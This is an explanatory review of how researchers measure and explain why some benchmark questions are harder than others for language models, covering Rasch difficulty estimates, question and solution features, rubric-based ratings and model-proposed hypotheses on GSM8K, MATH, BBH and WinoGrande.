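# Why some benchmark questions are harder than others for language models: feature-based analyses of difficulty in mathematical, logical and commonsense reasoning tests

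## What it means for a question to be hard for a language model

Researchers compare language models, which are programs that produce text, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. A benchmark score is an average over the whole set, which includes some questions that nearly every model gets wrong and others that almost every model gets right. Research on question difficulty tries to explain this difference. It uses statistical methods from educational testing, where examiners need to know how hard a question is before they use it, and public records of how thousands of models answered each question. The research is useful for test design because old benchmarks no longer distinguish between models as the models improve, and people writing new ones want to know what makes a question hard.

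In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) estimated the difficulty of every test problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, from the answers that language models gave on a public leaderboard. In one problem, Maddison has five boxes of 50 marbles and a friend gives her 20 more, and the solver must find how many she has (270). This problem was estimated to be harder than only 12% of the set. In another, estimated to be harder than 90%, Seth gives half his stickers to Luis, who uses half of those and gives the rest to Kris. Kris keeps 9 and gives the last 7 to Rob, and the solver must find how many Seth started with (64).

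The sticker problem is longer than the marble problem, at 43 words against 25. It involves four people, uses the word "half" twice, and needs three operations instead of two. The solver also has to work backwards, from the 16 stickers that reached Kris to the 32 that reached Luis and the 64 at the start. Any of these differences might cause a model to fail, and one pair of problems is not enough to tell which.

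Researchers therefore work with many questions at once. They call a question and its reference answer an item. A feature is any property of an item that someone can count or judge, such as its length or whether it requires working backwards. In a feature-based analysis, researchers measure how hard each item is, describe each item by its features, fit a statistical model that relates the features to the difficulty, and then edit some items to see whether changing a feature changes the difficulty. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, carried out the first three steps on mathematics, logic and common-sense questions. They edited only the mathematics and logic questions, because the features they found predicted little of the difficulty of the common-sense ones.

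The fourth step is there because features are often correlated. Longer problems tend to need more operations, so a link between length and failure may actually be due to the number of operations. *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?* (Srivatsa and Kochmar, 2024) gives a small example of an edit. In a problem about two boxes of macaroni, Llama2-70B, an open model from 2023, had to find the price per ounce, in cents, of the better buy. It correctly calculated $0.16 and $0.17, then picked the more expensive box. When the researchers added a note that a dollar is 100 cents, the model correctly answered 16 cents.

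All of this rests on the first step. If the difficulty number is off, the features will explain the wrong thing.

### The questions

GSM8K, one of four question sets that recur in this research, has about 8,500 math word problems. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), human writers composed the problems, and each takes two to eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic. Most can be solved without explicitly defining a variable, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Each problem comes with a solution in ordinary sentences, so researchers can count its steps. Difficulty studies mostly use the 1,319 problems in the test set.

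MATH is a good deal harder. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and a program can mark the answers by exact match once it has put them in a standard form (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and carry a difficulty label from 1 to 5. The label ranks problems within a subject, so a level 3 in geometry need not match a level 3 in algebra (*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, 2026). The leaderboard that supplies most public model answers used only the level 5 problems, so an analysis of those data can only compare hard problems with each other. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,324 of these problems.

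The logic questions come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how the makers of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a 2022 subset, selected its tasks. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no scores from human raters, or any marking scheme other than multiple choice or exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

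Cui and colleagues grouped six BBH subtasks that call for step-by-step deduction, with 1,396 items in total, under the name BBH-structured. Three of the subtasks ask for the order of three, five or seven objects, given a set of clues. The others involve colored objects, sequences of events in time, and a table of penguins. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counts 750 items in the three ordering subtasks. That is more than half of the group, so any account of difficulty in BBH-structured will lean towards what makes ordering problems hard.

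WinoGrande tests common sense with sentences that have a blank and two candidates to fill it. One example is roughly this: snow fell so heavily that Michael had to plow Kevin's driveway, because ___ needed his neighbors' help. The answer is Kevin, though either name fits the grammar. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how crowd workers wrote about 44,000 such items, starting from random topics on the how-to site WikiHow. Other workers checked that the sentences were hard but unambiguous.

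The makers then ran an automatic filter to remove items with statistical giveaways. They turned each sentence into a list of numbers with an older language model, trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and discarded items that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until 12,282 items remained. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that researchers use the 1,267 validation items because the test answers are not public. People get 94% of WinoGrande right. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, and the open model Pythia 12B scored 66.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

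### Counting right answers

The simplest way to measure difficulty is to ask a model the same question several times and count the correct answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Srivatsa and Kochmar gave each of four open models every GSM8K problem five times, at a temperature of 0.8, and calculated the fraction of correct answers. On the test problems, this success rate averaged 0.37 for Llama2-13B, 0.36 for Mistral-7B, 0.56 for Llama2-70B and 0.64 for MetaMath-13B, a model with extra training in mathematics.

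Five attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model solves a problem. A problem that a model solves half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of being solved on all five attempts or on none (2 × (1/2)^5). Estimates between 0 and 1 are just as noisy. For the later steps of their analysis, Srivatsa and Kochmar kept only the problems with a rate of exactly 0 or 1, which left 668 of the 1,319 test problems for Llama2-13B.

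More attempts would fix that, but one model's failures would still reflect both the difficulty of the item and the quirks of the model. MetaMath-13B solved 528 of the test problems on all five attempts, while Mistral-7B solved only 111. The four models agreed on far fewer problems. All of them solved the same 31 on every attempt and failed the same 96 on every attempt. Cui and colleagues make this point against methods that look for patterns in a single model's errors, arguing that the weaknesses these methods find are unlikely to carry over to other models.

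Their own approach collects one answer per item from each of thousands of models, instead of repeated answers from the same model. The results go into a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it did not. For GSM8K the table has 5,000 rows and 1,319 columns, or about 6.6 million cells. The average of a column is the item's mean accuracy, the share of models that solved it. If the 5,000 models answered independently, the sampling error of that share would be below one percentage point, but the models are not fully independent.

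### The Rasch model

Mean accuracy is already a usable measure of difficulty. Most studies go one step further and fit a model from item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The simplest is the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It also goes by the name 1PL, for one-parameter logistic. Each language model has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

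P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Take a model with ability θ = 1. It solves an item with b = 0 about 73% of the time, an item with b = 1 half the time, and an item with b = 2 about 27% of the time. The same arithmetic for two other abilities gives this table:

| Ability of the model | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 1 | Item with b = 2 |
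|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| θ = 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| θ = 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Fitting the model means finding the values of θ and b that best account for the zeros and ones in the response matrix. Cui and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues both used the py-irt package, which uses an approximate Bayesian method. It starts from a prior guess about each value and updates the guess with the data. The prior matters for extreme items, because without it an item that no model solved has no finite best-fitting difficulty. Bayesian fits also give the uncertainty of each estimate. Ding and colleagues rescaled difficulty to run from 0 to 1 and estimated it at 0.19 ± 0.11 for the marble problem and 0.76 ± 0.30 for the sticker problem.

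When every model answers every item, the Rasch model ranks the items exactly as mean accuracy does. In the plain version, without priors, the best-fitting difficulty b of an item is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. Because the same models answer every item, the expected number depends only on b, and it falls steadily as b rises. The three models in the table, for example, should give about 2.1 correct answers to an item with b = 0 (0.50 + 0.73 + 0.88), 1.5 to one with b = 1, and 0.9 to one with b = 2. An item with more correct answers therefore always gets a lower b. Cui and colleagues rely on this when they test edited questions, using plain accuracy instead of a refitted difficulty.

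Accuracy compresses differences in difficulty near 0% and 100%. For a given language model, a drop from 95% to 88% looks smaller than a drop from 73% to 50%, yet each corresponds to about one unit of Rasch difficulty, b. Each extra unit divides the odds of success by about 2.7, wherever on the scale it falls. This makes it easier to add up the contributions of several features, as in the linear logistic test model, an extension of the Rasch model in which b is a weighted sum of features.

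The Rasch model's other advantage over mean accuracy is that it can account for missing answers. Suppose only strong models (θ = 2) attempted one item, only weak models (θ = 0) attempted another, and each group got its item right half the time. The two items have the same mean accuracy, but the Rasch model gives the first a difficulty of b = 2 and the second b = 0. This comparison requires other items that both groups answered, to show which group is stronger. In public data, the gaps tend to lie between datasets. For example, Kordi and colleagues had answers from 5,870 models on GSM8K and 4,354 on BBH. They fitted each dataset separately, so these gaps did not affect comparisons within a dataset.

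Separate fitting has a price, though. Suppose we add 3 to every ability and 3 to every difficulty. Every gap θ − b stays the same, so every predicted chance stays the same, and no data could tell the new values from the old. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and the software or the prior settles it by convention. Within one fit this is harmless, because the difference between two items survives any such shift. Between two fits it is not. Here are the difficulties that Cui and colleagues obtained by fitting each set of questions on its own:

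| Benchmark | Models | Mean difficulty | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5,000 | 1.13 | 1.85 | −3.40 | 7.29 |
| BBH-structured | 3,811 | 0.14 | 1.19 | −2.83 | 4.86 |
| WinoGrande | 5,000 | −0.70 | 1.67 | −3.92 | 5.09 |

The mean difficulties of GSM8K and WinoGrande are not on a common scale, so the 1.83-unit gap between them does not show that GSM8K is harder by that amount. If the fit centers abilities near zero, each mean shows at most how hard its benchmark was relative to the ability of the average model in its own pool. Rescaling difficulties to the range from 0 to 1 does not make the benchmarks comparable, since it only sets each benchmark's lowest difficulty to 0 and its highest to 1. A common scale would require models that had answered both sets, a single fit to all the answers, and the assumption that the same ability governs arithmetic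 and pronoun resolution.

Some researchers add a term for guessing. In the version that Ding and colleagues used, each item has a floor c, the chance of getting it right by luck:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

With c = 0.5, the chance of guessing correctly between WinoGrande's two options, a model with θ = 1 solves an item with b = 1 in 75% of cases instead of 50%, and it still solves an impossibly hard item in 50%. This is more realistic for multiple choice, but Kordi and colleagues found that the fit did not always separate an item's difficulty from its floor. An item that almost every model solves may be easy, or it may be hard with a very high floor, so some easy items were given a high difficulty. A version with four parameters per item, which allows for a ceiling below 100%, placed items that no language model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because a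 low ceiling was enough to explain the failures. Kordi and colleagues went back to the plain Rasch model, which Cui and colleagues also used.

### What can distort the number

The plain Rasch model has no separate term for guessing, so lucky answers lower an item's estimated difficulty. If every model guesses blindly on a two-option item, about half get it right, and the fit places the item at the middle of the pool's ability, as if it were of ordinary difficulty. Very hard items with the same number of options therefore get similar difficulty estimates, unless misleading options push accuracy below chance. In BBH-structured, accuracy from guessing also varies by subtask. Kearns lists five answer options for the penguin questions and up to seven for the ordering questions, so guessing gives 20% accuracy on penguin questions and as little as 14% on ordering questions. Some apparent differences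 in reasoning may therefore come from the number of options. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the successor to BBH, has questions that are much harder to answer correctly by guessing and was designed to minimize shortcuts.

Some questions are too hard for guessing to explain. The hardest WinoGrande item in the fit by Cui and colleagues has a difficulty of 5.09, at which a model with ability 0 would succeed about 0.6% of the time, while random guessing between the two options would succeed about 50% of the time. Most of the models probably preferred the same wrong option, either because the sentence misleads them or because the reference answer is wrong.

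Some benchmark items have wrong reference answers. A model that solves such an item correctly gets a zero, so the item looks harder as models improve. The GSM8K paper estimates, from how often workers agreed on answers, that fewer than 2% of the problems contain breaking errors, which would be at most 26 of the 1,319 test problems. Kordi and colleagues found five wrong labels in samples from the hardest tenth of GSM8K, less than 4% of that group, and concluded that bad labels cannot account for the overall spread of difficulty. That seems right, but a few faulty items among the hardest can still affect a particular analysis. Cui and colleagues found that flawed reference answers are associated with much higher difficulty.

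Measured difficulty also depends on how the scoring program reads the answer. On GSM8K a model writes out a solution, and a program has to find the final number in it. Srivatsa and Kochmar used what they call soft matching for this. Whether "16", "16 cents" and "$0.16" all pass depends on the rule, and in the macaroni problem a correct calculation can easily end in the wrong unit. On a set of competition problems, Ding and colleagues marked an answer incorrect if their software could not parse it. In each case a formatting error is recorded in the response matrix as a mathematical error. A cap on output length can also cut off a long solution before the final answer. On WinoGrande there is no text to parse, because the leaderboard compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the two options.

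Contamination has the opposite effect. If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer from memory, which makes the item look easier than it is. Kearns names this among the main reasons to distrust benchmark scores. Uneven exposure is the worst case for a difficulty analysis. If all the items in a benchmark leaked equally, their order of difficulty might survive, but an item that circulated widely online would rank as easier for reasons unrelated to its features. Researchers cannot identify such items from a response matrix.

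The distortion that is hardest to assess comes from the choice of models. Kordi and colleagues refitted the Rasch model to random subsets containing 25%, 50% and 75% of their models. The order of the items barely changed, with rank correlations with the full pool between 0.998 and 1.000, where 1 means an identical order. The number of models therefore matters little. But a random subset has about the same mix of models as the full pool, so the test cannot show how a different mix would affect the order.

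Anyone can take an open model, train it a little further and submit the result, so leaderboards fill up with near-duplicates. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac cut the leaderboard's March 2024 population from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. Thousands of models may therefore provide only as much information as hundreds, and a popular base model with many variants counts many times in estimates of what is hard. Researchers can also choose models deliberately, as Ding and colleagues did when they searched for a subset whose ranking of items by accuracy came as close as possible to human judgments of difficulty. The rankings of the marble and sticker problems come from a pool chosen this way, so one should be cautious about using them as evidence that models and people agree.

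### Where the answers come from

Running thousands of models on thousands of questions is expensive, so nearly everyone who studies item difficulty at this scale reuses existing answers. The main source is the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its team ran every submitted model through the same public testing software and published the answers item by item. An early version included GSM8K and WinoGrande, with five worked examples in the prompt before each question. The second version used six other tests, including BBH and the level 5 problems of MATH. According to Kearns, it closed to submissions on 13 March 2025 with results for 4,576 models, which had 64 different architectures and ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Its creators said they closed it because the six tests had become obsolete as models got better at reasoning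 and at acting as agents.

The second source, *RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025), collects such records for the study of routers, programs that send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. It contains more than 200 million results from over 8,500 models on twelve benchmarks, including GSM8K, WinoGrande, BBH and the level 5 problems of MATH. Cui and colleagues took their response matrices from it, covering 5,000 models for GSM8K and WinoGrande and 3,811 for BBH-structured.

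Both collections consist almost entirely of open models. WinoGrande requires open models because its scoring method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option, so Ding and colleagues could not test the commercial models of 2024 on it. Huang and colleagues add that most of the models in RouterEval are small, and that individually they perform well below the mainstream models of their day.

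The models are also old by the standards of the field. For their editing tests, Cui and colleagues chose models that already had answers in RouterEval. These included TinyLlama-1.1B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B on BBH-structured, all from 2023 or 2024. RouterEval appeared in March 2025, the month the leaderboard closed, so neither source contains newer models. Items described as hard in a 2026 paper were usually hard for small and medium-sized open models from two or three years earlier.

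Researchers have to test whether the same items stay hardest for stronger models. Kordi and colleagues began with two models from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025, which they had not used to fit their difficulty estimates. Both models did worse on items with higher estimates.

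## How a question is turned into a list of features

Once every item has a difficulty number, researchers describe each item with the same set of numerical features, which they can compare with its difficulty. They get these features in four ways: counting things in the question, counting things in the reference solution, having a language model rate the item on written scales, or having a language model propose the features itself.

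The macaroni problem from GSM8K shows how the four differ. Oliver can buy a 30-ounce box for $4.80 or a 20-ounce box for $3.40, and the better buy costs 16 cents per ounce.

Srivatsa and Kochmar describe each GSM8K problem by 23 features. Twelve are computed from the question alone, nine from the reference solution alone, and two by comparing the question with the solution.

### Counting in the question

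Length comes in three versions: words, sentences and tokens, which are the word fragments that a language model reads. Each model cuts text into tokens in its own way, so one question can have several token lengths. The reading grade comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

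The macaroni problem has 81 words, 6 sentences and about 109 syllables. It therefore averages 13.5 words per sentence and 1.35 syllables per word, which gives a grade of about 5.5. The formula can give implausible grades for very short or odd texts, and the grades of GSM8K questions range from −1.9 to 26.3.

Two features need a parser, a program that splits a sentence into nested phrases. The first, syntactic depth, is the number of layers of nesting, averaged over the sentences. The second is the number of noun phrases, which can be high because one noun phrase can contain others. "The price per ounce" can count as three: the whole phrase, "the price" and "ounce". The average GSM8K question has 18 noun phrases in 46 words. Two other features count prepositions and coreferences, which are words that refer back to something already named, as "he" does to Oliver.

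For the remaining question features, Srivatsa and Kochmar count the quantities written in digits and those written in words, such as "half" or "twenty-two", and measure how rare the tokens are. They measure rarity by a token's position in the model's vocabulary list, assuming that common tokens come first. They average this position over all tokens in the question and separately over the numerals alone.

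A reader can score about half of these features with a pencil:

| Feature of the question | Average in GSM8K | Macaroni problem |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 45.9 | 81 |
| Sentences | 3.4 | 6 |
| Reading grade | 4.2 | about 5.5 |
| Prepositions | 1.8 | 11 |
| Quantities in digits | 4.4 | 4 |
| Quantities in words | 1.1 | 1 |

The preposition row looks wrong, because English text has far more than 1.8 prepositions in 46 words. Srivatsa and Kochmar call this feature "prp_count", and PRP is the usual parser label for a personal pronoun, so their program probably counted pronouns. The macaroni problem, for example, has two pronouns.

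The rarity of numerals is also a doubtful feature because Llama2 splits every number into single digits, and all ten digits sit close together near the end of its 32,000-entry vocabulary. The average position of the digits therefore hardly depends on whether a number is unusual. In the reference solutions it is about 28,600, with a standard deviation of only 777. A link between this feature and failure would be hard to interpret as evidence that models struggle with rare numbers.

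Even a correct count doesn't capture the meaning of the words. If the macaroni problem asked for the worse buy, with the highest price per ounce, its length, nesting and numbers would stay the same, but the answer would change from 16 to 17. Length also varies with other properties in logic questions, as it does in arithmetic. For example, an ordering task with seven objects is longer than one with three.

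Question counts still have two advantages. They cost almost nothing, and they use only what the model saw when it answered.

### Counting in the solution

Operations in GSM8K solutions are easy to extract automatically with a short search pattern because the solution writers put each calculation between double angle brackets. Srivatsa and Kochmar count additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and opening brackets separately. They also count the quantities in the solution and measure the rarity of its numerals the same way as for the question. Two more features are the number of times the solution uses its most frequent operation, which they somewhat confusingly call the "unique count", and diversity, which is the number of different operations divided by the total number of operations.

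The name "diversity" is misleading because the measure falls as solutions get longer. A solution with a single addition scores 1.0, the maximum, while one that uses each of the four operations twice scores 0.5 (four distinct operations out of eight). A high value may therefore reflect a short solution rather than a varied problem.

The two remaining features come from comparing the question with its solution. Parameter usage is the share of the question's numbers that the solution uses, and a value below 1 should mean that the question contains distracting numbers. World knowledge is the number of quantities in the calculations that neither appear in the question nor result from an earlier step. One example is the 7 used to convert weeks to days.

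The definitions give different scores to two correct solutions of the macaroni problem. The reference solution works in cents: 480 / 30 = 16 and 340 / 20 = 17. The other works in dollars, as Llama2-70B did, and converts to cents at the end: 4.80 / 30 = 0.16, then 3.40 / 20 = 0.17, then 0.16 × 100 = 16.

| Feature | Average in GSM8K | Solution in cents | Solution in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 0.62 | 2 | 2 |
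| Multiplications | 1.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses of the most frequent operation | 2.28 | 2 | 2 |
| Diversity | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Parameter usage | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| World knowledge | 1.10 | 2 | 1 |

The parameter usage of 0.50 assumes that the program matches numbers exactly, which fits the fact that no problem in GSM8K scores above 1.0. Under exact matching, 30 and 20 count as used, while $4.80 and $3.40 count as distractors because the solution writes them as 480 and 340, even though the problem has no distractors. World knowledge is 2 for the same reason, although the solver needs only one outside fact, that a dollar is 100 cents. Both scores reflect the solution writer's habit of converting units without writing out the step more than they describe the problem.

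Some steps the solver must take do not appear in either solution. One is choosing the lower of two prices, where Llama2-70B went wrong. Because this is not an arithmetic operation, none of the 23 features counts it.

Solution counts can also be used on fewer benchmarks than question counts. MATH has full worked solutions, but they are written for human readers and their calculations are not marked. BBH and WinoGrande items have only an answer, so researchers need another way to describe the reasoning, such as running the problem through a logic solver or asking a language model.

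### Rating an item against written scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate each item. Its system, ADeLe, gives an item 18 ratings, called demand levels, from 0 (the item does not need the ability being rated) to 5+ (it needs a very high degree of it).

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities: attention, understanding language, producing language, abstraction, three kinds of metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), modelling other minds, quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and spatial reasoning. Five cover knowledge, in natural science, social science and the humanities, formal science, the applied professions and everyday life. The last two are atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume.

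Volume, the amount of work a question requires, is a separate feature because it can make a question harder without requiring more advanced reasoning. The 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gives the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. It is much harder than one addition but needs no more quantitative reasoning. Atypicality, which measures how unfamiliar an item is, similarly helps analysts account for contamination by separating the effect of memory from the effect of reasoning.

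Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that defines the ability and describes each level with three example tasks, known as anchors. Here is one anchor per level for quantitative reasoning, in shortened form:

| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Name the capital of Japan |
| 1 | Say who has more apples, a person with 7 or a person with 5 |
| 2 | Find the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount |
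| 3 | Find how long bacteria that double every 30 minutes take to grow from 100 to 10,000 |
| 4 | Use calculus to find the volume of a solid that a rotating region forms |
| 5+ | Design a drug trial that allows for several confounding variables |

The macaroni problem is closest to the level 2 anchors. One level 4 anchor for logical reasoning is to find an order for recording seven albums that meets five conditions, which is almost the same task as the seven-object ordering questions in BBH-structured.

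GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rates each item on each scale. It receives the rubric and the item, reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. The prompt has no slot for the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues applied all 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

A nineteenth score, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100. It is 0 if the question reveals its own answer and 100 for a good open question, and multiple-choice options lower it. Analysts can use it to account for guessing, which the plain Rasch model leaves out.

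Demand levels can also be compared between benchmarks, unlike Rasch difficulties from separate fits. A level depends on the rubric and the rater, so level 3 in quantitative reasoning should mean the same on GSM8K as on BBH, but only if raters apply the rubric consistently.

To check this, people rated 900 items and then settled on a consensus through the Delphi method, in which raters revise their scores over several rounds after seeing the views of the others. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called rWG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

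rWG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings)

The index is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they are as scattered as random ones. In the usual form of the index, random ratings over six levels have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. If two raters give a 2 and a 3, the variance of their ratings is 0.5 and the index is 0.83. If they give a 2 and a 4, the index drops to 0.31.

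| Scale | Among people, before consensus | Human consensus and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Modelling other minds | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Knowledge of applied professions | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Social science and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 18 scales | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Two raters who always differed by exactly one level would average 0.83, so these scores are good but not precise. GPT-4o's 0.86 does not show that it rates better than a person, because a consensus is less noisy than an individual rater. The index can also overstate agreement on a scale that few items use, because raters who agree that a chemistry question needs no mind modelling raise the index without testing whether they can tell level 3 from level 4.

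Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, which should not affect the ratings, and had GPT-4o rate them again. Agreement between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.92 and was lowest for everyday knowledge, at 0.74. The choice of rater matters more than the order of the options. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, agreed with the human consensus at 0.83, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B at 0.74.

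Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated some of the 900 items at least two levels higher than the human raters did, and none two levels lower. On a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, for example, the human raters gave 0 for knowledge of applied professions and GPT-4o gave 4. The rubric for that scale excludes pure natural science, so GPT-4o seems to have rated how advanced the biology was, which belongs on a different scale.

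### Letting a model propose the features

All the features so far come from a list that people wrote in advance, and the list can leave out what matters, as the macaroni problem showed. Cui and colleagues instead give a language model examples of hard and easy items and ask it how they differ. Each difference it suggests is called a hypothesis and is a statement that is either true or false of an item, such as "the solver must set up an equation". The procedure has five steps.

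Cui and colleagues divide each benchmark into three parts, each covering the full range of difficulty. For GSM8K, they use 719 items to generate hypotheses, 400 to select them and 200 to test them. They use the test items only in the final evaluation.

**Showing contrasts.** Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, sees items from the first part in two formats, for 30 rounds each. In the group format, it sees 20 hard and 20 easy items together. A program chooses them by ranking the items by difficulty, cutting the ranking into ten equal buckets and picking two buckets at least three places apart. Each pair of buckets is weighted by the square of the distance between them, so the top and bottom buckets (distance 9, weight 81) are nine times as likely to be picked as any one pair at distance 3. Fewer pairs exist at larger distances, so the most likely distance in the first round is 7. The program lowers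 the weight of a pair or an item each time it is used, which spreads the rounds over the whole set.

In the pair format, Gemini is given five pairs, each with one hard and one easy item. The two items must differ by at least 4 units of Rasch difficulty on GSM8K and WinoGrande, and by at least 3.5 on BBH-structured. A model that solves the easier item half the time would solve an item 4 units harder about 2% of the time. The items in a pair do not share a topic, so Gemini has to ignore many differences unrelated to difficulty.

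In both formats, Gemini receives the question, the reference answer and the measured difficulty of each item. Its instructions are to propose properties that someone could check on a new question without knowing its difficulty, and to avoid topic labels and vague statements such as "requires careful reasoning". With the same number of questions shown, mixing the two formats usually produced hypotheses that predicted difficulty better than those from either format alone. About 200 questions were enough for a good result. Wide contrasts worked better on GSM8K, and narrower ones on BBH-structured.

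The 60 rounds produced 376 hypotheses on GSM8K, 235 on BBH-structured and 171 on WinoGrande. Another model turned each hypothesis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then grouped hypotheses whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Within each group, a language model merged near-equivalents and kept the distinct hypotheses. This left 233, 127 and 146 hypotheses, respectively.

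HypoGenic, an earlier method that Cui and colleagues ran for comparison, does too little merging, so at least six of its 20 final hypotheses on GSM8K are different wordings of the claim that problems with more steps or operations are harder.

A second Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judges which hypotheses apply to each item. It receives one item with its reference answer and a list of hypotheses, and it answers 1 or 0 for each hypothesis. When uncertain, it must answer 0. The judge does not see the item's difficulty, so it cannot use it to decide which hypotheses apply.

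Two of the hypotheses kept at the end are easy to mark by hand for the macaroni problem. The first is that the solver must derive a rate, ratio or percentage instead of just applying one. The mark is 1 because the solver has to work out two prices per ounce. The second is that the solver must set up and solve an algebraic equation. This problem doesn't require one, so the mark is 0.

Cui and colleagues choose among 233 binary features using LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. The penalty pushes the coefficients of weak or redundant features to exactly zero, and the remaining features are selected. When features overlap, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Cui and colleagues therefore fit it 100 times, each time on a random 75% of the items, and keep the hypotheses whose features it selects most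 often. Merging duplicate hypotheses first matters because the selections could otherwise be split between two versions of the same good hypothesis, leaving both out.

According to the main text, these samples come from the 400 items set aside for selection, but an appendix describes them as samples of the training items. The check would be weaker if the samples included items Gemini had already seen. The final predictor used 40 hypotheses on GSM8K, 12 on BBH-structured and 44 on WinoGrande.

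### What each method costs and what it leaks

The four methods need different inputs and different amounts of work. The table gives the work for the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K:

| Method | What it needs | Work | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in the question | The question | One run of a program | Numbers |
| Counts in the solution | A worked solution, preferably with marked calculations | One run of a program | Numbers |
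| ADeLe demand levels | The question, and rubrics that experts wrote once | 23,742 ratings by a language model | 0 to 5 |
| Proposed hypotheses | The question, the reference answer and measured difficulties | 60 rounds of proposals and 307,327 yes/no marks | 0 or 1 |

The judge can mark many hypotheses in one answer, so the last row takes less work than it appears to. Estimating difficulty takes more, because it requires answers from many models before there are any hypotheses. ADeLe can describe an item without such answers, but an interdisciplinary team first had to write and test its rubrics.

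Hypotheses are the easiest of the four to interpret. A test writer who learns that deriving a rate makes a problem hard can write more problems that need one, but it is less clear how to use the finding that syntactic depth matters. However, a yes/no mark loses detail. One hypothesis about logic questions is that the solver must order at least five entities, so questions with five objects and seven objects get the same mark.

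Counts are perfectly repeatable but can still be wrong, as the prepositions show. Cui and colleagues' procedure includes no human check of the judge's marks, but the HypoGenic duplicates allow an indirect test. Two of them describe problems that need more than three distinct mathematical operations. The judge marked 85 of the 200 test items for one and 87 for the other. Yet the average difficulty gap between marked and unmarked items was 1.52 for one and 1.33 for the other, so the judge did not mark quite the same items. Estimates for rare properties are more sensitive to marking errors. The final GSM8K hypothesis about faulty reference answers has a coverage (the share of items with the property) of 1%, or two of the 200 test items, so one wrong mark would change its estimate a great deal.

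Circularity is the easiest problem to overlook because it makes the results look better. A language model that rates the difficulty-related properties of questions may be reporting what is hard for itself. GPT-4o was both the rater in ADeLe and one of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, so they checked whether its rating errors correlated with its failures to solve the questions. The correlations averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, which is reassuring, although those for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on small samples. A few of the anchors in GPT-4o's rating instructions are also benchmark items, such as a question about the prices of beef and chicken, so it was given the right level for those items.

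The hypotheses of Cui and colleagues also come partly from sources other than the data. Their instructions to Gemini list aspects to consider for each benchmark, and GSM8K has been public since 2021, so Gemini may have read earlier claims about what makes GSM8K problems hard. Testing on unseen items protects against hypotheses that fit the examples by accident, but it does not show where a hypothesis came from.

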